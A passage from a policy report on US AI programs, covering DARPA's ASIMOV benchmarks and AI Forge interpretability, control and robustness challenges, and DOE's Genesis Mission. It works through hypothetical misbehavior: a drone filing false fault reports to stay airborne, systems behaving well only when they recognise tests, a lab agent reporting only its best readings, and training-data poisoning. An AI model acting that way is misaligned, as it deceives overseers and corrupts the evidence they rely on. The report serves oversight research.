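- Coverage is the share of cases that a benchmark can evaluate. If it handles 800 of 1,000 scenarios, coverage is 80%, which is the target for the first phase. The second-phase target is 95%.
- Repeatability is the share of trials in which small variations leave the score at the correct level. If 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same score, it is 60%. The targets are 68% and then 95%.
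- Compactness measures how far a team can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage. Going from 100 inputs to 40 gives a compactness of 2.5. DARPA hadn't set a target.

Repeatability is the most questionable of these. A benchmark that gave every scenario the same level would look perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only if somebody knows the correct level. Small changes to a scenario can also matter a great deal ethically. If a child walks ten meters into the blast area, the score should change. DARPA plans for government testers and an advisory group on ethics, law and society to review the benchmarks, which provides a human check but doesn't resolve disagreements among the reviewers.

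In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven performers, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Its plan allowed two one-year phases, so the work would finish around the end of 2026 if DARPA funded both. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," but he thought the stakes were too high not to try. He also thought even an incomplete benchmark would help people agree on what to measure.

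That modest aim seems achievable. A commander who learns that a weapon has never been tested in a scenario with a false red cross has a reason to keep it away from clinics, even if nobody agrees on its ethical score. The scores would be more dangerous if officials took "level 8" as permission to deploy. DARPA wants the benchmarks to fit Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but its solicitation doesn't give the benchmarks authority to block a weapon.

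ASIMOV is slightly better suited than In the Moment to detecting a system with goals of its own. Its suggested observations include whether a weapon can disengage or deactivate, and test ports could reveal a problem even when the system's decisions are correct. Both would still miss a system that, like the surveillance drone, misbehaves only outside tests, and a system may easily recognize a simulator full of generated scenes.

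## Interpretability and control research: AI Forge

DARPA launched AI Forge in June 2026 to fund university research on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does, based on its internals or its behavior. When planning the program, DARPA explicitly accounted for the possibility that an AI system's learned goals might differ from what its operators intend, which it hadn't done for SABER or In the Moment.

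### From one sentence to a program

AI Forge grew out of one sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence called for DARPA to lead a program on the three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's first research agenda, quotes the sentence in a footnote.

A White House memo on research priorities for fiscal 2027 included the same subjects. Agencies were to emphasize the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, along with their robustness and security. The memo listed these after new AI architectures and more efficient techniques, in a paragraph about keeping the U.S. lead in AI.

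The emphasis had changed within seven weeks of the launch. On July 21, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, set priorities for fiscal 2028 in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). They made the Genesis Mission, the effort to speed up science with AI, a central priority and didn't mention AI interpretability, AI control or adversarial robustness.

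The White House may still be interested, since AI Forge was already under way. Kratsios and Vought also told agencies to favor work that industry is unlikely to do on its own, and DARPA justifies AI Forge as work of that kind. But they gave agencies less reason to request new funding for interpretability. They also asked for investment in laboratories where AI systems form hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to plan further ones, which will increase the need for research on controlling such systems.

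In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop to choose the research questions with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. Marge, who manages the program, describes the result as an unclassified roadmap that the participants reached by consensus. DARPA published it on June 1 as 15 challenges, five for each subject. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement, says the challenges will be reviewed every six months.

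DARPA justifies spending public money on these problems by arguing that companies neglect them because solving them brings no immediate profit. In Marge's words, the market "will not solve this organically". This argument is convincing for an agent that has to handle secret and unclassified files without mixing them, since few commercial customers need one. It is less convincing for other challenges, because a bank would also like to know why an agent sent money to the wrong account, and a company that sells agents could profit from a test that predicted their failures.

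### Finding the cause of a decision

DARPA complains that many interpretability methods show only that some feature "mattered". The heat maps that XAI's researchers tested are of this type. The first interpretability challenge instead calls for causal claims about which mechanisms inside a model produce a decision and what those mechanisms will do under stress.

Suppose researchers want to know why the surveillance drone reports false landing gear faults at sea. In its network, they find unit A, which is active over open water, and unit B, which is active when the radio link is weak. Both were active during every recorded false report, because the drone has only lost its link over water. The researchers can't tell from the records which unit is responsible, but they can find out with an experiment.

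1. Replay the flights that ended in false reports on a copy of the network, with A held inactive. The false reports continue, so the drone doesn't need A to make them.
2. Replay the same flights with B held inactive. The false reports stop.
3. Use this to predict something new, such as that activating B over land will also produce false reports.
4. Test the prediction on flights that played no part in the first two steps.

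DARPA cares most about the last two steps because it wants operators to be able to predict a model's behavior as well as explain it. Someone who knows about B can warn that the drone will also misbehave in a valley with poor reception, where it has never flown.

In a real network, more than one unit may be enough to cause a false report. If B and a third unit, C, are each enough, holding only B inactive changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that B is harmless. The reports would stop only if both were held inactive. Testing every combination of 30 units would take more than a billion experiments (2³⁰), so researchers need a good idea of which combinations to try. The method also requires someone to have noticed a failure. The drone made no false reports on the test range, so nobody there would have known to look for B.

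DARPA also suggests using the same causal methods to find new scientific concepts. A model trained on scientific data may have learned a concept that scientists don't have yet, and researchers might be able to extract it and check whether it is sound.

The second challenge concerns failures that develop slowly in systems whose internals investigators cannot inspect. Suppose an agent places 200 supply orders over a month, and a unit runs out of fuel in the last week. Every order looked reasonable, but investigators suspect a wrong figure in a depot record from the third day. They can rerun the month with the figure corrected, but one rerun proves little because the agent's choices vary between runs. If the shortage occurs in 18 of 20 reruns with the wrong figure and 2 of 20 with the right one, the error is a likely cause. The difficulty is knowing which of the month's thousands of details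 to change. DARPA also wants reliable logs of what such systems do, so that investigators can work out who or what was responsible.

Experts currently do much of this work by hand, and the third challenge is to automate it. DARPA sees a risk that software will generate fluent but false explanations, which would make people trust a system too much. It therefore wants the explanations to be checked continuously.

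The fourth challenge extends interpretability to agents, including how they form goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories. When an agent does something its operators didn't intend, researchers should be able to form testable hypotheses about where the behavior came from, such as a particular part of its training. For the drone, they would trace the false reports to the reward for hours of surveillance. This is more useful than blocking the reports, because the same reward might lead the drone to find other ways to stay in the air.

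The last interpretability challenge concerns AI systems that do science better than the people checking them. DARPA calls for progress on "scalable oversight", alignment researchers' term for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. One approach is to have other AI systems judge the work, and DARPA asks how to tell whether those judges are reliable.

### Five questions about control

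DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is closer to what alignment researchers call alignment than to what they call control. The five challenges can be summarized as the following questions.

1. Will a model notice when it is out of its depth, or when its instructions or circumstances have changed, and ask a person what to do?
2. Do operators know exactly what is running, which parts an AI wrote, what has changed since the last version and how the change affects the risk?
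3. Can operators confine an agent that they don't trust and still get useful work from it?
4. Can they correct or pause an agent in the middle of a fast mission, with incomplete information?
5. Do an agent's test results predict how it will perform in use?

Asking for help is valuable only if a model does it at the right times. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and refers 50 to a person. If those 50 include 15 of the wrong ones, only five errors get through. Few commanders would want an agent that referred 600 decisions, even though that might catch all 20 errors.

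A model that judges its own uncertainty perfectly could still have the wrong goal. The surveillance drone isn't unsure when it reports a false fault, because it has learned that staying in the air is rewarded. To be safe, it would have to be unsure whether its goal was right, which is different from being unsure whether it can see the runway. DARPA asks for models that defer when their goals change, but a model whose goal was wrong from the start might never defer.

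Confinement involves a trade-off with speed. If an agent takes 10,000 actions on a mission and checking each one takes half a second, the checks add 83 minutes. Checking only the 100 most serious actions adds 50 seconds, but then safety depends on knowing in advance which actions are serious, and a serious one, such as a false fault report, might look like routine maintenance data.

### Tests that predict behavior outside tests

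The question about test results goes further than AI Quantified, whose theorists predict some test results from others. DARPA wants AI Forge's researchers to use test results to predict performance in real use. DARPA says today's benchmarks fail at this because they leave out the complications of actual operations and because capable agents can game them by learning that they are in a test.

The second problem makes the usual calculation unreliable. Suppose the drone would misbehave on a share *f* of real flights, but recognizes a share *r* of test flights as tests and behaves well on those. Testers then see a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*f*. If *f* is 1% and *r* is zero, the drone has almost no chance of passing 3,000 test flights without a failure. If *r* is 99%, testers see a failure rate of 0.01%, and the drone has a 74% chance of passing.

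Testers who knew *r* could allow for it. After *n* flights without a failure, they could be 95% confident that *f* was below about 3/[*n*(1 − *r*)]. For 3,000 flights and an *r* of 99%, that bound is 10%, compared with 0.1% if the drone recognized no tests. But testers don't know *r*, and for any number of flights, the bound becomes useless as *r* approaches one. Making tests harder to recognize would lower *r*, and DARPA asks for benchmarks that can remain useful as the systems they measure improve.

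DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, as well as average performance. Suppose one agent makes a $1,000 mistake on one mission in 100, and another makes a $5 million mistake on one in a million. The average loss per mission is $10 for the first and $5 for the second, so the second looks better on average. In 10,000 test missions, the first would make about 100 mistakes, while the second would have a 99% chance of making none, so testing would probably not reveal the $5 million mistake.

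Testers can find some rare failures much faster than by waiting for them if they deliberately disturb a mission, for example by cutting a radio link or giving contradictory orders, and observe what the agent does. These tests don't show how often such disturbances happen in reality, so testers need that number from another source to estimate the risk.

DARPA describes test results as one part of an assurance case that also draws on interpretability, monitoring and containment. This is sensible because a model's internals could still provide useful evidence if the model behaved well in every test. But the parts aren't fully independent, since a poor understanding of the model could weaken both the tests and the monitoring.

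### Robustness without clean data

The robustness challenges cover many of the same attacks as GARD and SABER but focus more on language models and agents. The first challenge concerns poisoned training data. DARPA says that it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, and that a small, constant number of altered files can be enough to plant a backdoor.

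An attack that needs a constant number of files is harder to defend against as models grow than one that needs a constant share of the collection. If 500 files are enough, they make up one in 2,000 files in a collection of a million, and one in 2 million in a collection of a billion. The defender of the larger collection has to search a thousand times as many files to find the same 500, with no extra work for the attacker.

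DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit what bad data can do, even if nobody finds the data. One way to get a provable limit is to split the training data into 50 groups, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. If the vote on a question is 40 to 10, an attacker would have to change at least 15 votes to prevent a majority for the original answer. Each bad file affects only the model trained on its group, so 14 bad files can't change the result. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which would be a serious handicap for a frontier model.

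The next two challenges involve attackers that are AI systems or that take over some of the defenders' agents. An automated attacker can try thousands of variations a second. At 1,000 attempts a second, a filter that stops 99.99% of them lets one through every ten seconds on average. DARPA aims to make such attacks require a lot of resources, which is more realistic than trying to stop them all.

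DARPA wants designs for groups of agents that keep working when an enemy controls some of the members. If two drones in a group of seven report false positions, the other five can outvote them. But if all seven run the same model, an attack that works on one may well work on the rest, and no voting rule helps when most of the drones report false positions.

The fourth robustness challenge is about systems that keep learning in the field. DARPA asserts that the benefits of continual learning "outweigh the risks" and concludes that researchers must make it secure. Continual learning is useful if an enemy changes tactics every week. But a system that learns every day is no longer quite the system that engineers tested, and its goals could change without any attacker. DARPA discusses slow poisoning by an adversary in detail but says much less about goals changing without one.

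The last challenge is to develop measures of robustness credible enough to support certification and deployment decisions. AI Forge has no power to make those decisions. Its first agenda has no numerical targets, unlike the GARD and AIQ solicitations, so it will be harder to tell whether a project has succeeded.

### Alignment's vocabulary and the mission's

DARPA uses several concepts from alignment research in the control challenges. It describes objectives that fail to capture what people want, agents whose learned goals diverge from their operators' intent, and tests for "deception and goal drift". It also names evaluation awareness as a problem and imagines an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and might cause physical harm.

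DARPA describes goal misgeneralization, a term borrowed from alignment research, as a learned capability that works in training and then fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean that the capability carries over to the new situation but the goal doesn't. The surveillance drone, for example, can stay at sea because it still flies well there. DARPA's wording would instead fit a taxiing network that can no longer navigate at dusk, and a researcher who took it literally could answer the challenge just by making the model more accurate. DARPA does introduce the term as a "failure of intent", so it may have had the usual meaning in mind.

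The table compares four of the agenda's worries with the conditions that DARPA attaches to solving them.

| Worry | Condition |
|---|---|
| An agent's learned goals diverge from its operators' intent | Confining it shouldn't make it less effective on its mission |
| An agent departs from their intent during a task | Correcting it shouldn't disrupt fast operations |
| Data or code from one AI introduces misalignment into another | Tracking it should support a rapid pace of deployment |
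| An enemy corrupts a system as it learns | The system should go on learning in the field |

Each condition is reasonable, since an army has no use for an agent confined so tightly that it can't do anything. But a condition can conflict with the safety concern it qualifies. For example, the only reliable way to confine an agent might make it too slow for air defense. DARPA acknowledges such trade-offs and wants researchers to find the best compromise, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for putting an agent into service.

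DARPA's central hypothesis for the program is that research on the three subjects can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. NSF's *AI Forge* describes this as the principle behind the program's design. Making systems more reliable serves both adoption and safety when agencies are holding back because systems are unreliable. The two goals conflict if the research shows that a system can't be trusted for some job, because the useful result then is that an agency doesn't adopt it.

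DARPA would probably reply that it wants "justified confidence", which also means declining to use systems that don't justify it. The agenda supports that reading because it demands evidence that officials can audit. It also covers the groundwork for keeping "meaningful human control" over systems more capable than today's. But DARPA doesn't describe what would happen if people lost that control, or whether they could get it back.

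### The second agenda

DARPA had a second agenda ready within months. GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, outlined it in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* and said the next schedule would follow on October 23. The new agenda has nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance.

| Subject | Challenges in the second agenda |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
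| Control | Enforce authorized limits; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous research and experiments |
| Robustness | Protect missions from adaptive adversaries; keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system up to date |

Some of this is reorganization. The challenge of checking superhuman science moved from interpretability in the first agenda to assurance, where it fits better. The other assurance challenge returns to the Assured Autonomy idea that the argument for trusting a system should change as conditions do. Its scope is now wider because an agent's model, tools and mission can all change within a month.

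The challenge on autonomous research is the more significant addition for alignment. The first agenda listed the AI scientist as one example under confinement, and controlling such systems is now a separate challenge. The new challenge's title could refer to a system that runs chemistry experiments, one that develops better AI, or both. GovSignals introduces the control challenges by asking whether people can keep authority over agents as "automated AI capabilities grow", which suggests that AI development is at least part of the concern.

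Two other clues support this. DARPA had already listed artificial intelligence, alongside chemistry and biology, among the sciences where AI systems might make discoveries. In a review of recent models, Marge labeled two February 2026 releases "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to improve AI.

Controlling research of that kind is harder than controlling a drone, because a drone's operators can at least state where it should fly, while the purpose of research is to find something nobody specified. If an agent changes its successor's training, the harm may also appear only in the successor, after the agent has passed all its own checks.

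The new headings also drop continual learning, the tracing of AI-generated components, and evaluation that predicts real performance as separate challenges, though such evaluation could come under predicting failures or assurance. A small program has a better chance of covering the shorter list.

### How a project gets its money

DARPA leads AI Forge, with NSF as co-leader. The nonprofit Riverside Research manages the competition and signs the contracts, and a Governing Council chooses the projects. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information to universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year, with several awards annually. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

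GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out how the selection works.

1. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. The Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where they present their ideas.
3. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

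The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead but excluding computing. If DARPA funded five projects at that limit, the total would be $7.5 million before computing costs, and at least ten of the 15 challenges would have no project. A year is also short for causal interpretability, because researchers have to find a mechanism before they can test predictions based on it. DARPA reviews the challenges every six months, so they will probably have changed by the time a project finishes.

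The short projects suit a field in which a model can be out of date within months. They also let DARPA drop a bad idea before spending much on it. Kratsios and Vought wanted agencies to make more use of both fast grants for exploratory work and grants of five years or longer for research whose results take time. AI Forge funds only short projects, though a team can apply again in a later round.

The Department of Energy does not appear to be involved in the program. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, US Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but not DOE. National laboratories can't join a university's team, which keeps the money for universities but excludes people with experience running large models on secure computers.

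The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. No award was publicly known by early December, so the evidence about AI Forge so far covers only its plans.

### What the companies give and get

Frontier companies have models that universities can't afford to build and know about failures that outsiders haven't seen. In Marge's diagram of the program, these companies sit on a scientific advisory board, and project resources include credits for using frontier models. The diagram also appears to give the companies a role in selecting projects, although the Governing Council must approve each one.

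AI developers' participation might help DARPA get finished research into use, which it has long struggled to do. If a university finds a better way to detect deception in a model, only the model's developer can build it into the next version. A developer that helped define the research problem is more likely to try the resulting method. The program's open licensing also removes one obstacle. GovSignals says that project results should carry permissive open-source licenses, so any company can use them, including competitors outside the program.

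Model credits may help less with interpretability than with testing. They usually pay for a model's outputs, while the experiment with units A and B requires reading and changing values inside the network. Universities can do that on models with downloadable weights, but those may behave differently from the models that agencies buy. DARPA promises access to frontier-scale models but doesn't specify whether this includes access to their internals, which could matter more for the causal challenge than the size of the grant.

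In return, the companies get influence over how others will judge their products. DARPA tells them they can gain "national security credibility" and help shape "the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. Company experts may also read what universities submitted to the request for information. A company that sells agents to the military benefits from tests that its agents pass, and even without bad faith it could steer attention toward problems it already knows how to solve.

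The need for consensus could add to this influence, because one participant's strong opposition might keep a subject off the final list. The deployment decisions in the first agenda are about what government agencies should put into service. DARPA doesn't ask when a company should stop training a model or hold back a release. That may only reflect the limits of DARPA's role, but those decisions matter most if a dangerous model could do harm before any agency bought it.

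The agenda includes points that are unflattering to the industry, which is some evidence that companies didn't write it to suit themselves. It describes safeguards added around models as brittle, says that current benchmarks don't predict real performance, and raises the possibility that agents will deceive their testers. The government also makes the final choice of projects and can use the six-month reviews to add subjects that the companies would have avoided.

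AI Forge will face a harder test if a university finds that an advising company's model deceives its operators. The program's projects must qualify as fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish, and open licenses would let others repeat the work. But the company could still control access to the model, and a team that depended on the company's credits for its next project would have a reason to word its findings cautiously.

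## Trustworthy AI for science: from FASST to the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy is building AI systems that carry out scientific research, and people may struggle to check some of the results (a problem AI Forge's researchers are also to study). The department's laboratories already have methods, developed for simulations of physical systems, for deciding when to trust a computer's answer. Under these methods, a model is trustworthy if its predictions are accurate enough for a stated purpose and there is evidence of how large its errors could be.

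The Department of Energy describes its AI work in similar terms. Its *What is Super Intelligence?* describes efforts to improve the "reliability, robustness, and rigor" of AI methods for use in research. ("Super intelligence" here is the administration's new term for AI in general.) In laboratory slides, the department promises "trustworthy scientific output", and in older slides, Pruet gives "high-consequence national security applications" as a reason for wanting trustworthy AI. These descriptions concern whether people can rely on a result, not whether the system that produced it was pursuing the goal that scientists gave it.

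### Three checks on a scientific model

Suppose engineers want an alloy for a reactor pipe that must withstand 100 megapascals (MPa) of stress. A computer model predicts that a new alloy will fail at 160 MPa. The engineers would check this prediction in the following ways.

- Verification establishes whether the program solves its equations correctly. The engineers could repeat the calculation in finer steps. If the answer moves by 5 MPa, they have a rough idea of the numerical error.
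- Validation establishes whether the equations describe the real world well enough. The engineers could make samples of similar alloys, pull them until they break, and compare the results with the model's predictions. Suppose the two differ by up to 15 MPa.
- Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the prediction could be from the truth when every source of error counts. Here it includes both errors above, as well as differences between batches of metal, which might change the strength by up to 20 MPa.

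AI adds a step to this work. If the simulation takes a week, engineers may train a neural network to imitate it and answer in less than a second. They then have to check the network against the simulation as well as the simulation against experiments. Overview slides from the Department of Energy list these imitations, called surrogate models, among the methods for its current AI program, along with "physics-informed" models that have scientific laws built into them. Those laws can rule out impossible answers, such as a machine that creates energy, but a prediction can obey every known law and still be wrong about an alloy's strength.

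Validation also covers only alloys similar to the samples. Scientists often use AI to find materials unlike any they know, so validation may be weakest for the predictions they most want.

### Margin and uncertainty

The nuclear weapons laboratories combine such estimates into a ratio, *M*/*U*. The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, so the laboratories now use computer models, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether warheads would work. For each condition a warhead must meet, the margin *M* is the difference between its predicted performance and the minimum it needs, and *U* is the uncertainty in that difference. A ratio above 1 means the margin is larger than the uncertainty, and a higher ratio gives more confidence.

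For the alloy, *M* is 160 − 100 = 60 MPa. If the three errors are independent, *U* is √(5² + 15² + 20²), or about 25 MPa, and *M*/*U* is 2.4. If all three errors could be at their worst together, *U* is 40 MPa and the ratio falls to 1.5. If the alloy contained an element that wasn't in any of the samples, the engineers might raise their estimate of the model's error from 15 to 60 MPa. The model's prediction would be the same, but with independent errors *U* would be 63 MPa and the ratio 0.95, so they would need more experiments before using the alloy.

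The ratio usefully separates a design's margin from its designers' uncertainty, but it isn't a probability. If *U* represents two standard deviations of a bell curve, a ratio of 2.4 implies that the alloy has about one chance in 800,000 of being too weak. If the true *U* is twice the engineers' estimate, the chance is about one in 110. Part of *U* usually rests on expert judgment, so an overconfident expert can make the alloy look much safer than it is.

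A language model fits this scheme in some cases. Suppose a laboratory requires a model to answer at least 95% of questions about its safety manual correctly, and the model gets 97% of 1,000 questions right. The margin is 2 points and the sampling error at 95% confidence is about 1.1 points, so the ratio is 1.9. But Faghih and colleagues found that rewording questions typically changed models' average accuracy by up to five points. With a *U* of 5, the ratio is 0.4, so whether the model passes depends on which uncertainties the laboratory counts.

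The margin is harder to define for a model that writes experimental plans, because a plan has no single quantity to compare with a minimum. Small errors in text can also have large effects, such as when a plan tells a technician to keep a furnace above 700°C instead of below it.

Another limitation, more important for alignment, is that a model with evaluation awareness, unlike an alloy, may behave differently when tested, so a *U* measured in tests could be too small for real use.

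An AI agent might also affect the measurements. For example, an agent that runs a robotic laboratory and was rewarded in training for finding strong alloys could test the same alloy 20 times and report only the highest reading. If the readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the highest of 20 will be about 19 MPa too high on average. An alloy that fails at 141 MPa would appear to fail at 160, and the true margin would be 41 MPa instead of 60. Engineers with a complete record of the tests would notice this immediately, but they might miss it if the agent also keeps the record.

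### FASST: a proposal without a budget

The Department of Energy spent several years planning a large AI program. Its laboratories held workshops in the summer of 2022, which led to the department's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). On May 7, 2024, the Biden administration announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk compared the idea to a version of ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

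FASST had four pillars: data in a form that AI can use, computing infrastructure, "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models and systems, and applications. The department would prepare the data from its scientific facilities, build more energy-efficient supercomputers, use both to train models, and then adapt the models to problems in science, energy and security.

The pillar on models contained the main promise about safety. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that researchers, including 40,000 scientists at Department of Energy laboratories, would be able to develop trustworthy foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The promise is mostly about scientific tools that work. But FASST's planners also considered other hazards, since a briefing by Stevens (2024) covers the department's duty to test AI models for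 nuclear and other weapons risks.

A bipartisan Senate bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. Utility Dive quoted Paul DeCotis, a consultant, as saying that the use of AI needed a "sound and responsible governance and compliance structure".

The department also issued a request for information on how to carry out the plan. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, replied on November 11, 2024. It called FASST one of the government's most significant efforts to realize AI's potential and praised the department for seeking input so early.

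Congress never passed the bill, and the new administration dropped the name. FASST's old web address now leads to the Department of Energy's general introduction to "super intelligence", which doesn't mention FASST. The page still lists work on "Responsible SI", including assessments of models' scientific abilities and places where developers can safely test AI systems. Many of FASST's other ideas and some of its people carried over to the program that followed. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who gave the 2024 briefing, now directs the new program's model consortium.

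### The Genesis Mission and its platform

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and laboratories in one platform, train scientific models on the data, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The mission has since adopted the broader goal of doubling American scientific productivity and impact within a decade.

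The platform is officially called the American Science and Security Platform. The order requires it to include computing for training and running large models, simulations, foundation models for particular sciences, secure access to data, and tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". NNSA funds some of the teams developing it, and the department's Office of Science funds two others.

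The American Science Cloud supplies the infrastructure, connecting supercomputers and data at the laboratories and providing software for directing agents. The Department of Energy's slides list "telemetry & control" as part of that software, and "access control" and "risk ownership" among the cloud's security functions. Telemetry could be very useful for overseeing the agent in the alloy laboratory, because it might record all 20 tests in a log that the agent couldn't edit.

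The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) develops models and reusable software for the teams working on particular scientific problems. All 17 national laboratories take part, along with companies and universities.

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former IBM executive, directs the mission. He told a House committee in December 2025 that some parts were already working. A scientist could ask a question, and the software would reserve supercomputer time, wait for the results, analyze them and start an experiment, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Gil also said that some of the platform's models would have openly available weights and others would be classified.

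The department showed the platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, 2026. The demonstration was a recording, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). It showed users signing in once, choosing a model from a "Model Access Gateway" and starting work without going through procurement. They can also use simulation agents and laboratory data, and connect their own tools.

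Using companies' models is convenient but makes validation harder. Suppose a team spends three months measuring how often a commercial model misreads laboratory notes, and the company then replaces the model. The new version may well be better, but the team's error estimate doesn't apply to it. With downloadable weights, the team could keep using the version it tested.

### What the challenges ask for

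The order called for at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance, and the Department of Energy chose 26. They include fusion energy, quantum algorithms, nuclear cleanup, and the electricity grid. Each entry in the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* explains a problem, how AI could help, why the department should do the work, and what the country would gain.

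Several entries include requirements that a safety engineer would recognize, although the requirements vary a lot.

| Challenge | What the department wants | How people are to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to nuclear threats | A system that keeps learning and gives advice during a crisis | Rigorous red-teaming, risk estimates that include uncertainty, and human approval that auditors can check |
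| Nuclear energy | Reactors at least twice as fast to deploy, with operating costs down more than 50% | Explainable AI and people involved in the workflow |
| Particle accelerators | Machines that tune themselves | Robust uncertainty quantification and models that respect physics |
| New materials | A loop of prediction, manufacture and testing | Systems that are "interpretable, trustworthy" |
| Autonomous laboratories | AI that proposes hypotheses and directs experiments | Better repeatability through automation |

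The entry on nuclear threats has the strictest safeguards. This is sensible because misreading a radiation detector could lead a government to evacuate a city, whereas a wrong prediction about a battery material wastes a few days in the laboratory.

The entry on autonomous laboratories is less reassuring because it describes human-driven experiments as a bottleneck and doesn't mention human approval or limits on what an experiment may do. Such a laboratory could still have good physical safeguards, since existing rules on chemicals, radiation and equipment apply whether a person or an AI agent is in charge. But those rules generally assume that a trained person chooses the experiment.

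In a challenge on materials for nuclear weapons, the department wants AI agents to invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and deliver "only the best options" to scientists. This could cut months of work to days, but scientists could approve only methods the agents had already selected. If an agent discards 98 of 100 methods, it has made most of the decisions before anyone reviews the remaining two. Checking a random sample of the rejected methods would help scientists find out whether the agent discards good ones.

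### The money and the first projects

In December 2025, the department announced the first awards, totaling $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The money was for the American Science Cloud, ModCon and related work on data and models. ModCon was to get $30 million, with Stevens as principal investigator, according to a department award list.

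In March 2026, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition. Phase I awards offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II awards offered $6 million to $15 million over three years. The competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

The department announced the first 278 awards at the July summit. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Most of the awards are small, but the largest, $60 million for a nuclear energy project, is four times the advertised Phase II limit.

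The Department of Energy announced twelve more Phase II projects and six Phase I projects on October 8 in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). It puts the total at 297. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million for the October Phase II awards. FedScoop had reported $250 million for the July allocation. If the two figures don't overlap, the department has committed about $409 million, well above the sum it first advertised.

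The call had 21 topics. Seventeen came from the list of challenges, except for the security challenges, which NNSA handles separately. The other four addressed "crosscutting needs" of the platform: adapting scientific software to new computers, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity for AI-driven research, and AI for fluid flow in energy equipment. The reasoning topic could support work on whether a model's conclusions follow from its evidence, and the cybersecurity topic could help protect an agent from attackers. None of the four is specifically about uncertainty, alignment or keeping control of an agent.

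A Phase I team must show with numbers whether its method is on course to give researchers an "AI advantage". After about six months, the department decides whether the team may compete for a larger award. This review resembles DARPA's practice of setting a test in advance, and it should eliminate projects that only sound impressive. But whether it rewards trustworthy science depends on how each team measures the advantage.

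Suppose a group reports 10 promising alloys a year, and 9 hold up when other laboratories test them. With AI, it reports 40, and 20 hold up. The number of confirmed alloys has more than doubled, which would satisfy the mission's main goal, but the share of wrong claims has risen from 10% to 50%. The longer list helps an engineer who tests every alloy before using it, but it harms people who trust the published claims and degrades models that learn from them.

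### Which deadlines the department met

The order set deadlines counted in days from November 24, 2025. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports when the department published its challenges, and *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) covers later challenges from other agencies.

| Deadline | Requirement | What had happened by early December 2026 |
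|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Send the White House at least 20 challenges | Probably met. The department published 26 on February 12 |
| 30 days after that | White House to review the list and add other agencies' challenges | Apparently late. The White House announced additions in July, and there are now 33 |
| February 22 | Identify computing resources | Probably met. Department slides list 17 initial infrastructure partners |
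| March 24 | Identify data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | Unclear |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and the standards they need | Unclear |
| August 21 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Arguably met by the recording shown on July 22 |
| November 24 | Report to the president | Unclear. The department published a fact sheet that day |

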